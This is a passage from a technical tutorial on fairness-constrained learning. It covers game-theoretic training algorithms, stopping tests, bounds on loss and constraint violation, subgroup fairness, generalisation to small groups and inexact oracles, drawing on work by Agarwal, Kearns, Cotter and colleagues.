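Similar results exist in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions one after another. According to *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025), Müller and colleagues proved in 2024 that the last round converges for a constrained reinforcement learning problem. They added a regularisation term to the Lagrangian. This term penalises extreme moves, so that very different moves are no longer equally good for a player. Their algorithm has to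 go through the constraints one by one.

### When there are too many groups to list

EG's number of rounds grows slowly with the number of constraints, but the work in each round grows faster because the opponent has to update a score for every constraint. This becomes impossible if the constraints cover every subgroup that several protected attributes can define.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) shows why someone might want to constrain so many subgroups. Suppose a population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it satisfies parity for each attribute, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. The paper therefore requires either parity or equal false positive rates for every subgroup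 in a large family, and weights each subgroup's disparity by its size so that tiny subgroups count for little.

In their experiment, the data described 1,994 US communities, and a subgroup was any set of communities that a linear rule on 18 race-related attributes could pick out. Such rules can pick out more than $10^{40}$ different subgroups. The natural logarithm of $10^{40}$ is only about 92, so EG's limit on rounds would be roughly 18 times the limit for 160 constraints, but no computer can store $10^{40}$ scores.

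Kearns and colleagues solve this by exchanging the players' roles. Their opponent, the "Auditor", keeps no scores and puts the whole penalty on the most unfairly treated subgroup. The trainer, or "Learner", must now be the player with low regret. It uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, which sums the costs from all earlier rounds, adds random noise and calls the oracle to find the best classifier. Without the noise, the Learner could alternate between two classifiers and keep losing to the Auditor.

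The number of rounds in their guarantee does not depend on the number of subgroups. With a multiplier cap of $1/\nu$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, it is

$$T=\frac{4\sqrt n\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\nu^4}.$$

For 1,994 communities, $\nu=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 66 billion rounds. Each round also needs many oracle calls, because the Learner's move is a distribution over classifiers, and a program can only sample from it. The fourth power comes from the multiplier cap, and EG's limit would also have a fourth power if $B$ were $1/\nu$.

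In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues replaced this algorithm with fictitious play, a method from 1949 in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past moves. Each player computes one best response per round and needs no noise, but the known proof guarantees convergence only in the limit, with no polynomial bound on the number of rounds. With $B=10$ and linear regression as a stand-in for the oracle, most of their runs had largely levelled off after 6,000 rounds, though a few were still changing after 8,000.

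The Auditor's task is itself a learning problem. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people. If a simple rule based only on protected attributes predicts its decisions better than chance, either the people the rule picks out or everyone else form a subgroup whose acceptance rate differs from the overall rate. The converse also holds. Kearns and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally intractable in the worst case, even when a linear rule defines the subgroup. Ordinary learning methods often find one anyway, but when they find nothing, an unfairly treated subgroup may still exist.

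Some very large families of constraints are easy to audit. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, extend minimax fairness beyond the worst-off group. Among all models that minimise the highest group error, they look for those that minimise the next highest, and so on. A direct limit on the second-highest error is not a convex constraint. If one model has errors of 0.5 and 0 on two groups and another has 0 and 0.5, each has a second-highest error of 0, but an equal mix has 0.25. They therefore limit the sum of errors over every set of groups up to a given size. With 20 groups and sets of up to 10, there are 616,665 such sums. To find the most violated constraint, the Auditor only has to sort the 20 errors, because the $j$ worst-off groups have the largest sum of $j$ errors.

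In their version for regression, the Learner takes projected gradient steps on the model's parameters. This assumes a loss that is convex in the parameters, with bounded gradients, and a bounded set of permitted parameters. It needs no call to an exact oracle, and averaging the parameters over the rounds produces a single model. At stage $j$, which adds the sums over $j$ groups, the number of rounds is

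$$T_j=\frac{4j^2(GD+M)^2(2\alpha+jM)^2}{\alpha^4},$$

where $G$ bounds the gradients, $D$ is the diameter of the parameter set, $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ is the permitted error. With $GD=M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the first stage takes 230,400 rounds and the second about 3.1 million. The total number of groups doesn't appear in the formula, but the permitted error again enters as a fourth power.

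Eaton and colleagues return to the original roles for large families of groups. The trainer plays a best response by running a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the opponent has low regret even though it cannot list its constraints. When there are few enough possible states to tabulate, the opponent only needs an oracle that solves linear optimisation problems over the groups. For larger problems, the proof also requires a small "separator set", a collection of test cases in which any two groups differ on at least one. Groups defined by combinations of $d$ traits have such a set, made up of $d$ imaginary people who each lack exactly one trait, a different one for each person. The person without trait $j$ is excluded from exactly those groups that require trait $j$, so the $d$ test cases distinguish all $2^d$ groups.

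For families of groups without such a set, they also use fictitious play. It converges to the best constrained policy, but they have no polynomial bound on the time it takes.

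## What is guaranteed when the algorithm stops?

The worst-case limits run into the millions of rounds, but a run ends as soon as the suboptimality $\nu_t$ falls below the threshold $\nu$. The program computes $\nu_t$ directly from the average play, so the guarantees that follow from a small $\nu_t$ don't depend on the number of rounds. A modeller then wants to know how much less accurate the predictor is than the best fair one, and by how much it may exceed a constraint.

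### How the stopping test brackets the answer

Let $v$ be the largest amount by which the average predictor $\hat Q$ exceeds any constraint, or zero if it meets them all. The test compares the payoff of average play with two numbers:

$$U=\max_\lambda L(\hat Q,\lambda)=\mathrm{loss}(\hat Q)+Bv,\qquad D=\min_f L(f,\hat\lambda).$$

$U$ is the opponent's best result against $\hat Q$, and $D$ is the trainer's best result against the average multipliers $\hat\lambda$. The payoff of average play lies between them. When the algorithm stops, this payoff is within $\nu$ of both, so $U$ and $D$ are at most $2\nu$ apart.

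$D$ is also a lower limit on the loss of every randomised predictor that meets the constraints. If $Q$ meets them, its violations are all zero or negative, so multiplying them by non-negative prices can only lower the payoff:

$$D\le L(Q,\hat\lambda)\le\mathrm{loss}(Q).$$

After five rounds of the two-predictor example, the average predictor had a loss of 0.232 and met the cap, so $U=0.232$. The trainer's best reply to the average multiplier gave $D=0.208$. A modeller who doesn't know that the optimum is 0.220 can still conclude that no mix within the cap has a loss below 0.208, and that further rounds could lower the loss by at most 0.024.

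The stopping test must check both the trainer's side and the opponent's side. Suppose the average multiplier is zero and the predictor is $f_1$, the result of plain training. The trainer cannot gain by switching, so a program that checked only the trainer's side would stop there, even though group b's loss is 0.10 over its cap. A program that checked only the opponent's side would accept $f_2$ with a multiplier of zero, even though $f_2$'s loss is 0.06 higher than necessary. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), which extends the method to predictions with more than two classes, describes a stopping test that only compares the current mixture with single classifiers at fixed multipliers. However, its convergence theorem bounds the two-sided gap $U-D$, which is the quantity a program should compute.

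### Loss and excess violation

Both guarantees follow from one line. For any $Q$ that meets the constraints on the training data,

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat Q)+Bv=U\le D+2\nu\le\mathrm{loss}(Q)+2\nu.$$

Since $Bv$ is never negative, dropping it gives

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat Q)\le\mathrm{loss}(Q)+2\nu.$$

The loss of the returned predictor $\hat Q$ is therefore at most $2\nu$ above that of the best feasible predictor. It can also be lower, because $\hat Q$ is allowed to violate the constraints slightly.

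Solving the same line for $v$ gives

$$v\le\frac{\mathrm{loss}(Q)-\mathrm{loss}(\hat Q)+2\nu}{B}\le\frac{1+2\nu}{B},$$

because two losses between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. Agarwal and colleagues proved this bound in 2018, and it applies directly to bounded group loss (BGL). For statistical parity (SP), Agarwal and colleagues state $(2+2\nu)/B$ in the 2019 paper, since the classification costs that replace the loss range from $-1$ to 1.

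With $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, the permitted excess is 0.102 for BGL and 0.202 for SP. A modeller who asks for a slack of 0.05 under SP is therefore guaranteed only that the gap is at most about 0.25. The exact predictor in the admissions example had a gap of that size, and it admitted half of one group and none of the other at a cut-off of 0.65.

The 2 in the SP bound is larger than necessary. A predictor's average cost equals its discretised loss minus a constant shared by all predictors. Subtracting one cost from another cancels the constant and leaves a difference of two losses, which is at most 1. The bound for SP is therefore $(1+2\nu)/B$ too.

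Even this is usually far too pessimistic. Exceeding a constraint by $v$ costs the trainer $Bv$, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by about as much. The bound allows for the possibility that a small violation takes the loss all the way from 1 to 0. Under SP, we can rule that out with a predictor that gives everybody the same score, as long as the family contains one. It satisfies parity exactly, and under half the squared error the best such predictor has a loss of half the variance of the outcome, which is at most 0.125 for outcomes between 0 and 1. (Having to use the midpoint of a grid interval adds less than 0.0001 with 40 thresholds.) Putting it in the place of $Q$ gives

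$$v\le\frac{0.125+0.02}{10}=0.0145,$$

about a fourteenth of the published figure, and it holds even with a slack of zero.

These bounds are useful mainly for choosing $B$ and $\nu$ before a run. After the run, $v$ is known exactly for the training data, because the program computed it to get $U$.

### A bound that uses the right multipliers

The general bound shrinks only when $B$ grows. If $B$ is already larger than the multipliers the problem needs, the excess also shrinks with $\nu$, and much faster.

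Let $\lambda^*$ be a set of optimal multipliers for the game without a cap $B$, and let $\|\lambda^*\|_1$ be their total. Such multipliers exist whenever some predictor meets every constraint with room to spare. At these prices no predictor can get its payoff below $\mathrm{loss}(Q^*)$, the lowest loss that the constraints allow. That applies to $\hat Q$ as well, and none of its violations exceeds $v$, so

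$$\mathrm{loss}(Q^*)\le\mathrm{loss}(\hat Q)+\|\lambda^*\|_1\,v.$$

Violating the constraints by $v$ can therefore save at most $\|\lambda^*\|_1v$. Combining this with $\mathrm{loss}(\hat Q)+Bv\le\mathrm{loss}(Q^*)+2\nu$ gives

$$v\le\frac{2\nu}{B-\|\lambda^*\|_1}\qquad\text{if } B>\|\lambda^*\|_1.$$

In the two-predictor example, the optimal multiplier is 0.6. With $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, the excess is at most $0.02/9.4\approx0.002$, compared with 0.102 from the general bound.

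Nobody knows $\lambda^*$ in advance, but a predictor with room to spare limits its total. Suppose $\tilde Q$ stays below every constraint by at least a margin $m$. Its payoff at the optimal prices is at most $\mathrm{loss}(\tilde Q)-m\|\lambda^*\|_1$ and cannot be below $\mathrm{loss}(Q^*)$. Hence

$$\|\lambda^*\|_1\le\frac{\mathrm{loss}(\tilde Q)-\mathrm{loss}(Q^*)}{m}.$$

In the example, $f_2$ has a loss of 0.28 and is 0.10 below the cap, which gives $(0.28-0.22)/0.10=0.6$, exactly the right value. A modeller who doesn't know the 0.22 can replace it with the loss of plain training, 0.16, and get 1.2. So two training runs, one on everybody and one on group b alone, show that $B=2$ is high enough.

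Versions of this bound appear in the literature. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, use the average multipliers that the opponent actually played. In the notation used here, they prove

$$v\le\frac{U-D}{B-\|\hat\lambda\|_1},$$

and they bound the total of the average multipliers with a strictly feasible predictor in the same way. Consider the earlier pair near equilibrium, where the trainer drew $f_1$ with probability 0.52, the multiplier was 0.65 and $B$ was 2. The true excess was 0.004. Their formula gives 0.0079, the one with $\lambda^*$ gives 0.0077, and the general bound gives 0.505.

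Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, show that in some settings a cap of $B=2$ is enough for any data. They study yes-or-no decisions for two groups whose false positive rates may differ by at most $\gamma$, and they assume that the family contains, for each group, the classifier that accepts exactly that group's members. If the gap between a mix's false positive rates exceeds $\gamma$ by $v$, the modeller can repair the mix by using, with probability $v$, the classifier that accepts only the group with the lower rate. This adds at most $v$ to the error. Violating the constraint by $v$ therefore lowers the error by at most $v$, while the opponent adds a penalty of $2v$, so $v\le2\nu$.

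Their lender must stay within the limit at every step, so even an excess of $2\nu$ is too much. They tighten the constraint to $\gamma-2\nu$ before the run, which adds at most another $2\nu$ to the error. A modeller can do the same with a cap on a group's loss. With $B=2$ and $\nu=0.02$ in the two-predictor example, the excess is at most 0.029, so lowering group b's cap from 0.30 to 0.271 ensures the result meets the original cap on the training data. At a shadow price of 0.6, the lower cap raises the best attainable loss by 0.017.

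The repair does not work when parity is required at every threshold. Mixing in a predictor that scores everyone in one group 1 and everyone in the other 0 raises the first group's share above each threshold. If that group has too few people above 0.8 but too many above 0.3, this narrows the gap at 0.8 and widens the one at 0.3. Mixing in a constant score narrows every gap, but only in proportion to the gap's size, so a small slack requires a larger $B$.

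### Choosing B

For SP, the constant predictor has a gap of zero, which leaves a margin equal to the slack $\varepsilon$. When the loss is half the squared error, the optimal multipliers therefore sum to at most about $0.125/\varepsilon$. To keep the excess below 0.01 with $\nu=0.01$, $B$ must be 2 more than that sum. The next table uses two groups and 40 thresholds.

| Basis for choosing $B$ | $B$ | Limit on rounds |
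|---|---|---|
| Multiplier bound, slack 0.10 | 3.25 | 8.6 million |
| Multiplier bound, slack 0.05 | 4.5 | 16 million |
| Multiplier bound, slack 0.01 | 14.5 | 171 million |
| General bound, $(1+2\nu)/B$ | 102 | 8.5 billion |
| Published bound for SP, $(2+2\nu)/B$ | 202 | 33 billion |

All five rows guarantee an excess of at most 0.01. Because the limit on rounds grows with the square of $B$, using a better argument about the multipliers to justify a smaller $B$ reduces the limit by a factor of up to several thousand. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* sets $B$ to one divided by a chosen tolerance, which is roughly what the general bound recommends. For a tolerance of 0.01, that means $B=100$, about 22 times the value the second row requires.

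The outcomes in these calculations have the largest possible variance, with half at 0 and half at 1. Grade averages vary much less. If their standard deviation is 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, half the variance is about 0.011, and with a slack of 0.05 the multipliers total at most 0.23.

Setting $B$ below the total of the optimal multipliers does more harm than setting it too high, because the trainer may then keep violating a constraint and incurring the penalty, however many rounds are run. If the total of the average multipliers stays close to $B$ while a constraint remains violated, either $B$ is too low or the constraints are impossible to meet.

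### When no predictor meets the caps

Under BGL the caps may be out of reach, and the argument for the violation bound then breaks down because it compares $\hat Q$ with a predictor that meets them. Agarwal and colleagues use this for their final check. The algorithm returns $\hat Q$ only if

$$\mathrm{loss}_a(\hat Q)\le\hat\zeta_a+\frac{1+2\nu}{B}\quad\text{for every group } a,$$

where $\hat\zeta_a$ is the cap it trained with. Otherwise it returns nothing. If some predictor met the caps on the training data, the excess could not be larger than $(1+2\nu)/B$, so a larger excess proves that none does.

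The converse fails. With the impossible cap of 0.15 on group b in the two-predictor example, the trainer ends up with $f_2$, which exceeds the cap by 0.05. With $B=2$ and $\nu=0.01$, the check tolerates an excess of up to 0.51, so the algorithm returns $f_2$ without reporting that the problem is infeasible. It would do the same even with a cap of zero. The theorem still holds, because its guarantee of matching every feasible predictor is vacuous when none exist.

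Raising $B$ makes the check stricter but also raises the limit on rounds. Detecting an excess of 0.05 requires $B$ above 20.4, which multiplies that limit by about 100.

A direct test is cheaper. Choose non-negative weights $w_a$ for the groups and ask the oracle to minimise $\sum_aw_a\,\mathrm{loss}_a(f)$, leaving out the overall loss. If

$$\min_f\sum_aw_a\big(\mathrm{loss}_a(f)-\zeta_a\big)>0,$$

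then no mix of predictors can meet every cap, since a mix that did would make the sum zero or negative. In the example, training on group b alone returns $f_2$ with a loss of 0.20, and 0.20 is above 0.15, so one oracle call settles the matter. With several groups, the average multipliers from the run are natural weights to try. By the minimax theorem, suitable weights exist whenever the caps are out of reach, though the average multipliers may not be among them.

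Modellers who want to use BGL to find where they need better data should add such a test, because the built-in check detects only gross failures unless $B$ is large.

### From the training data to new people

Everything so far concerns the people in the training data. In their 2018 paper, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: the limited sample, the cap on the multipliers, and stopping before exact equilibrium. More rounds can make the errors from the cap and from early stopping as small as the modeller likes, but only more data reduces the error from the limited sample.

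For a single predictor chosen in advance, averages over $n$ people differ from the true averages by about $1/\sqrt n$. But the algorithm chooses its predictors after seeing the data, and a flexible family contains some that look fair on this particular sample by luck. Rademacher complexity measures how much room a family leaves for such luck. Give each of $n$ people a random sign $\sigma_i$, $+1$ or $-1$, by tossing a fair coin, and see how closely the best function in the family $\mathcal G$ matches the signs:

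$$R_n(\mathcal G)=\sup_{u_1,\dots,u_n}\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(u_i)\Big|\Big].$$

Here $u_i$ is the input for person $i$, and the outer supremum gives the worst case over inputs. A family containing a single function bounded by 1 has a complexity of at most $1/\sqrt n$. A family that can produce any pattern of zeros and ones has a complexity of about one half however large $n$ is, so its training results give no guarantee for new people. The theory assumes a complexity between these extremes, $R_n\le Cn^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ at most one half. According to Agarwal and colleagues, $\beta$ is one half for the vast majority of families, including linear functions with bounded weights and neural networks.

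For SP, the relevant family consists of the classifiers "$f(x)\ge z$", which can be more complex than the scores. A tiny change in a score hardly alters the loss, but it can move the score across a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues believe the constraints' dependence on this higher complexity is unavoidable.

The 2019 proof shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group's gap at every grid threshold is close to its true value for all predictors in the family at once. With $n_a$ people in group $a$ and $|\mathcal A|$ groups, the difference is at most

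$$2R_{n_a}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_a}}\Big(2+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{4N|\mathcal A|}{\delta}}\Big).$$

This margin covers only the error in the group's own share. The gap also depends on the share in the whole population, and the 2018 analysis includes a separate term for the error in that share. The whole sample is at least as large as any group, so adding this term at most roughly doubles the margin and does not change the rate at which it shrinks.

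The proof then carries the guarantee to new people as follows.

1. The modeller loosens each slack from $\varepsilon_a$ to $\hat\varepsilon_a=\varepsilon_a+C'n_a^{-\beta}$, with $C'$ large enough to cover the sampling error. The best predictor that is truly fair, $Q^\star$, then also counts as fair on the training data.
2. The algorithm can therefore be compared with $Q^\star$. On the training data, its loss is at most $2\nu$ higher, and its gaps exceed the loosened slack by at most the optimisation excess.
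3. Moving from the training data to the population adds a sampling error to both losses and to the gaps of $\hat Q$. Rounding the scores adds at most another term in proportion to $1/N$ to the loss.

If $\nu$, $1/B$ and $1/N$ all shrink in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$, the result for SP is

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat Q)\le\mathrm{loss}(Q^\star)+\tilde O(n^{-\beta}),\qquad |S_a(z)-S(z)|\le\varepsilon_a+\tilde O(n_a^{-\beta}),$$

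for every group and every threshold between 0 and 1. The notation $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. BGL has the same form, with the caps in place of the slacks and the complexity of $\mathcal F$ itself. If the BGL algorithm returns nothing, then with the same probability the caps are impossible for the whole population and not merely for this sample.

With these settings, the number of rounds grows as $n^{4\beta}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For $\beta=1/2$, this is the earlier figure of about $n^2$. $B$ has to grow with the data only because the proof uses the general violation bound. If the slack stays fixed above zero, the constant predictor keeps the sum of the multipliers bounded, so a fixed $B$ gives an excess of the same order as $\nu$. The number of rounds then grows as $n^{2\beta}$, which is roughly proportional to $n$ for $\beta=1/2$. For 10,000 people, $\nu=0.01$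 and a slack of 0.05, the limit falls from the earlier 8.1 billion rounds to the 16 million in the table.

### Small groups

The loss guarantee depends on the size of the whole dataset, but each fairness guarantee depends on the size of one group. A group that makes up 1% of 10,000 people has 100 members, so the sampling error in its gap is about ten times as large as the error in the overall loss. Collecting more data on other groups does not reduce the part of the error that comes from this group's own sample, and halving the group's margin of error takes four times as many of its members.

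The next table gives the margins from the explicit formula for two groups, 40 thresholds and $\delta=0.05$, with the complexity term set to zero, which is more favourable than any real family. For comparison, it also gives the standard error of a group's share at one threshold for a predictor chosen in advance, and the 95% margin for one group's shares at all thresholds at once when the modeller tests the finished predictor on $n_a$ new people from that group. The last margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n_a)}$, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

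| People in the group | Standard error at one threshold (at most) | Margin from a fresh test sample | Margin in the training guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.136 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.06 |

The training margin also counts twice, once in the loosened slack and once in the step back to the population. With 1,000 people in a group and a slack of 0.05, the theorem permits a true gap of about 0.44 before counting any optimisation error. To guarantee a true gap of at most 0.05 with this much data, a modeller would have to train with a slack below zero, which is impossible. The theorem gives the rate at which the error vanishes as data accumulate. To check whether a particular predictor is fair enough, a modeller should measure its gap on people outside the training data.

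Small groups also weaken the infeasibility check. By the same calculation, the BGL cap for a group with 100 members rises by at least 0.52. Half the squared error never exceeds 0.5, so every model meets the loosened cap, and the algorithm cannot report that the group's original cap is impossible to meet.

A group can be too small for the theorem's rate to apply. Agarwal and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of a group's share of the population rather than its count in the sample, so they require the expected number of group members in the sample to be at least $8\ln(2/\delta)$. For $\delta=0.05$ that is 30 people, or a sample of about 3,000 if the group makes up 1% of the population. The sample is then very likely to contain at least half as many members as expected.

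Cotter and colleagues reach similar conclusions from practice. They advise practitioners to expect constraints to hold less well on new data, especially when a constraint is based on little data, and to compare each group with the whole population instead of comparing small groups with one another. They also report, from follow-up work, that constraints can hold better on new data when the two players use different data sets, because the opponent then measures violations on people whose data the trainer did not use to fit the predictor.

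All these results assume that the training data are a random sample of the people the predictor will later score. Lending often breaks this assumption, because a lender learns whether someone would have repaid only after granting the loan. Bechavod and colleagues warn that a classifier can satisfy a constraint on the collected data and badly violate it among all applicants. They propose that the lender first accept everyone for a while, which treats both groups equally, and use these applicants to measure fairness from then on. With $T$ applicants in total, the initial period takes on the order of $\sqrt T$ of them and brings the true gap to within about $T^{-1/4}$ of the target. They also prove that any method that keeps the gap within $T^{-\alpha}$ at every step, for $\alpha$ below one half, must in some cases make on the order of $T^{2\alpha}$ more errors than the best fair classifier.

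## What remains of the guarantees when training is inexact?

The guarantees also assume that the oracle returns the best predictor for the weighted data. Linear least squares does this, apart from rounding error. Boosted trees and neural networks usually don't, and under statistical parity (SP) the exact problem is intractable in the worst case even for linear models. With an inexact oracle, a program can still measure the loss and violations of its predictor, but it may no longer be able to determine how much better another predictor could do.

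### An oracle with a known error

Suppose the oracle's answer always has a payoff within $\kappa$ of the lowest possible:

$$L(f_t,\lambda_t)\le\min_fL(f,\lambda_t)+\kappa.$$

The opponent's half of the convergence proof stays the same. In the trainer's half, each round can now fall short by $\kappa$, so the inequality becomes

$$L(Q,\hat\lambda_T)\ge\bar L-\kappa\quad\text{for every } Q.$$

The two players' possible gains then add up to at most $R_T/T+\kappa$, and the earlier guarantees become

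$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat Q)\le\mathrm{loss}(Q^*)+\frac{R_T}{T}+\kappa,\qquad v\le\frac{R_T/T+\kappa}{B-\|\lambda^*\|_1}.$$

Cotter and colleagues prove a result of the same form for an opponent that uses an additive update. More rounds shrink $R_T/T$ but do not change $\kappa$. Since the proof averages over rounds, $\kappa$ can also be the oracle's average error, so one bad training run in a hundred adds only a hundredth of its error to $\kappa$.

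A training routine is more likely to be accurate in relative terms, say within 1% of the lowest weighted loss, so its additive error grows with the multipliers. In the two-predictor example, the lowest weighted loss is at most $0.22+0.30\lambda$, because the best fair mix achieves that loss. An error of 1% is therefore at most 0.004 at the equilibrium multiplier of 0.6, but it can reach 0.032 at a multiplier of 10 and 0.30 at 100. If the multipliers stay that high for many rounds, the loss guarantee becomes too loose to be useful.

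### Why the reported suboptimality can be wrong

In practice, nobody knows $\kappa$. The stopping test relies on $U$, the opponent's best result against the average predictor, and $D$, the trainer's best result against the average multipliers. A program can measure $U$ however inexact the oracle is, because $U$ depends only on the predictor's own loss and violations. But $D$ has to be a true minimum over the whole family. A program that uses the oracle's answer instead may overestimate $D$ but never underestimates it, so the reported gap is at most the true gap.

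The two-predictor example shows how bad this can get. Let $B=2$, and suppose a faulty oracle returns the same predictor in every round.

| The oracle always returns | Average multiplier tends to | $U$ | Reported $D$ | True $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| $f_1$ | 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

In both cases the reported suboptimality tends to zero and the algorithm stops. With $f_2$, the loss is 0.28, although a fair mix could achieve 0.22. With $f_1$, group b stays 0.10 over its cap. A modeller can see the second failure in the group losses but may misinterpret it. With $B=20$ and $\nu=0.02$, the final check for bounded group loss (BGL) tolerates an excess of only 0.052, so the algorithm returns nothing. An empty result is supposed to prove that no predictor meets the cap, but $f_2$ meets it easily.

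With little extra computation, the program can compare the oracle's answer with all the predictors from earlier rounds. If one of them has a lower payoff at the same multipliers, the oracle's answer is not optimal, and the program should use the earlier predictor. This catches some errors, but not those where the oracle has never found a better predictor.

For BGL with squared error, a modeller can also settle for a weaker guarantee that does hold. In each round, the program fits both boosted trees and a weighted linear regression, and keeps whichever has the lower payoff. The trainer's inequality then holds against every linear predictor, so the final mix is nearly as good as the best mix of linear predictors that meets the caps. The exact linear fit also supplies a valid $D$ for this comparison. How close the mix comes to the best fair trees remains unknown.

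### Trees, networks and relabelled targets

Tree-based routines choose each split greedily, which can leave a large error. Suppose the outcome is 1 when two yes-or-no features agree and 0 when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree with two levels of splits predicts this perfectly. But no first split reduces the squared error, so a greedy routine may stop at the constant 0.5, with a loss of 0.125 instead of 0. Such cases are rare in real data, and boosted trees may do very well in practice, but their output doesn't show how far their loss is from the minimum.

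Neural networks are trained with gradient descent, which generally isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss. Cotter and colleagues still use it in place of the oracle. They acknowledge that the guarantees no longer hold for non-convex problems, and hope that the run produces enough good candidates to mix.

BGL does give one valid upper limit on a network's error $\kappa$, the weighted training loss, because losses cannot be negative. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly is therefore a nearly exact oracle. But such a network also appears to meet every cap on the training data, so the multipliers fall towards zero and the game no longer helps a group with high losses among new people. The opponent would have to measure the violations on separate data to have any effect.

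The relabelling heuristics for SP introduce a different kind of error because they change the problem that the training routine solves. In the earlier example of two students with identical features, the exact best response gave both a score of 0.25, while least squares on the relabelled targets gave 0.5. Averaged over the two students, the payoff at 0.5 is about 0.031 above the minimum, roughly three times a threshold of $\nu=0.01$. A better solver would not help, because least squares already solved the relabelled problem exactly.

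### Substitutes for the trainer only

Parity constraints pose another difficulty for gradient descent. A tiny change in a model's parameters usually moves nobody's prediction across a threshold, so the share of a group above the threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to adjust the parameters.

The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no count with a function that has useful slopes, such as the hinge $\max\{0,\,1+(f(x)-z)/w\}$. With width $w = 0.1$, a score at the threshold counts as 1, a score 0.05 below it as 0.5, and a score 0.2 above it as 3. If both players use this substitute, they enforce a limit on the hinge values, which can be much stricter than the limit on the actual share.

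Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the trainer needs slopes. The opponent can update its multipliers just by evaluating the true constraints. In their "proxy-Lagrangian", the opponent divides a total weight of 1 between the loss, which gets $\lambda_0$, and the $K$ constraints. Let $r_k(f)$ be the true violation of constraint $k$, and $\tilde r_k(f)$ a substitute that is never smaller. The players' objectives are

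$$\text{trainer: minimise } \lambda_0\,\mathrm{loss}(f)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\tilde r_k(f),\qquad\text{opponent: maximise } \sum_k\lambda_k\,r_k(f).$$

The trainer's loss is no longer the opponent's gain, so the game is not zero-sum and the minimax theorem does not apply. Finding an equilibrium of such games is PPAD-complete in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Cotter and colleagues therefore use a weaker kind of equilibrium, defined on the whole record of play:

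- The trainer could not have lowered its average cost by more than $\epsilon_f$ with any single fixed predictor.
- The opponent could not have raised its average payoff by more than $\epsilon_\lambda$ with any fixed rule for swapping its own moves, such as "put the weight that went to the loss on constraint 3 instead".

The condition on the opponent is stronger than low regret against fixed moves, and it gives the guarantee on violations directly. Weight on the loss earns the opponent nothing. Swapping it to constraint $k$ in every round would therefore have gained exactly the average of $\lambda_{t,0}\,r_k(f_t)$, which cannot exceed $\epsilon_\lambda$. Let $\bar\lambda_0$ be the average weight on the loss, and let the final predictor $\hat Q$ draw round $t$'s model with probability proportional to $\lambda_{t,0}$. Then its true violation of every constraint satisfies

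$$r_k(\hat Q)\le\frac{\epsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_0}.$$

For the loss, the paper proves

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat Q)\le\mathrm{loss}(f)+\frac{\epsilon_f+\epsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_0}\quad\text{for every } f \text{ that meets the substitute constraints.}$$

The final predictor nearly meets the true constraints, but the theorem compares its loss only with predictors that meet the stricter substitutes. This guarantee is no better in theory than the one from giving both players the substitutes. In practice, the trainer has more room to reduce the loss, because the opponent stops increasing the penalties as soon as the true constraints hold.

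Both bounds depend on $\bar\lambda_0$. If some predictor meets every substitute constraint with a margin $\gamma$ and losses lie between 0 and 1, then $\bar\lambda_0$ is at least $(\gamma-\epsilon_f-\epsilon_\lambda)/(\gamma+1)$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon_f=\epsilon_\lambda=0.005$, this lower bound is about 0.08. The violation can then be up to 0.06, and the loss up to 0.12 above the comparison, so the guarantee is useful only when the errors are very small.

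When the loss and the substitutes are convex in the model's parameters, gradient descent makes $\epsilon_f$ shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. For a neural network, $\epsilon_f$ is unknown, so the guarantee on the loss no longer holds. The bound on violations still holds because it uses only the opponent's regret and $\bar\lambda_0$, which a program can compute after the run. If the network keeps violating the constraints, $\bar\lambda_0$ falls towards zero and the bound becomes too weak to be useful.

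Protection against swaps also requires more rounds, with the number growing as $(K+1)\ln(K+1)$ instead of $\ln(K+1)$. With 160 parity constraints, that is 161 times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

Cotter and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data set, US census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained linear models and required that, among people who do earn that much, each group's rate of positive predictions be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives the test results, with each group's rate as a percentage of the overall rate. The lower two rows use the best mix of the models saved during training.

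| Training | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Substitutes for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Substitutes for the trainer only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The model overshot the target and had higher error when both players used the substitutes. When only the trainer used them, the model reached 95.0% for both groups on the training data and just missed it on the test data, with no increase in error.

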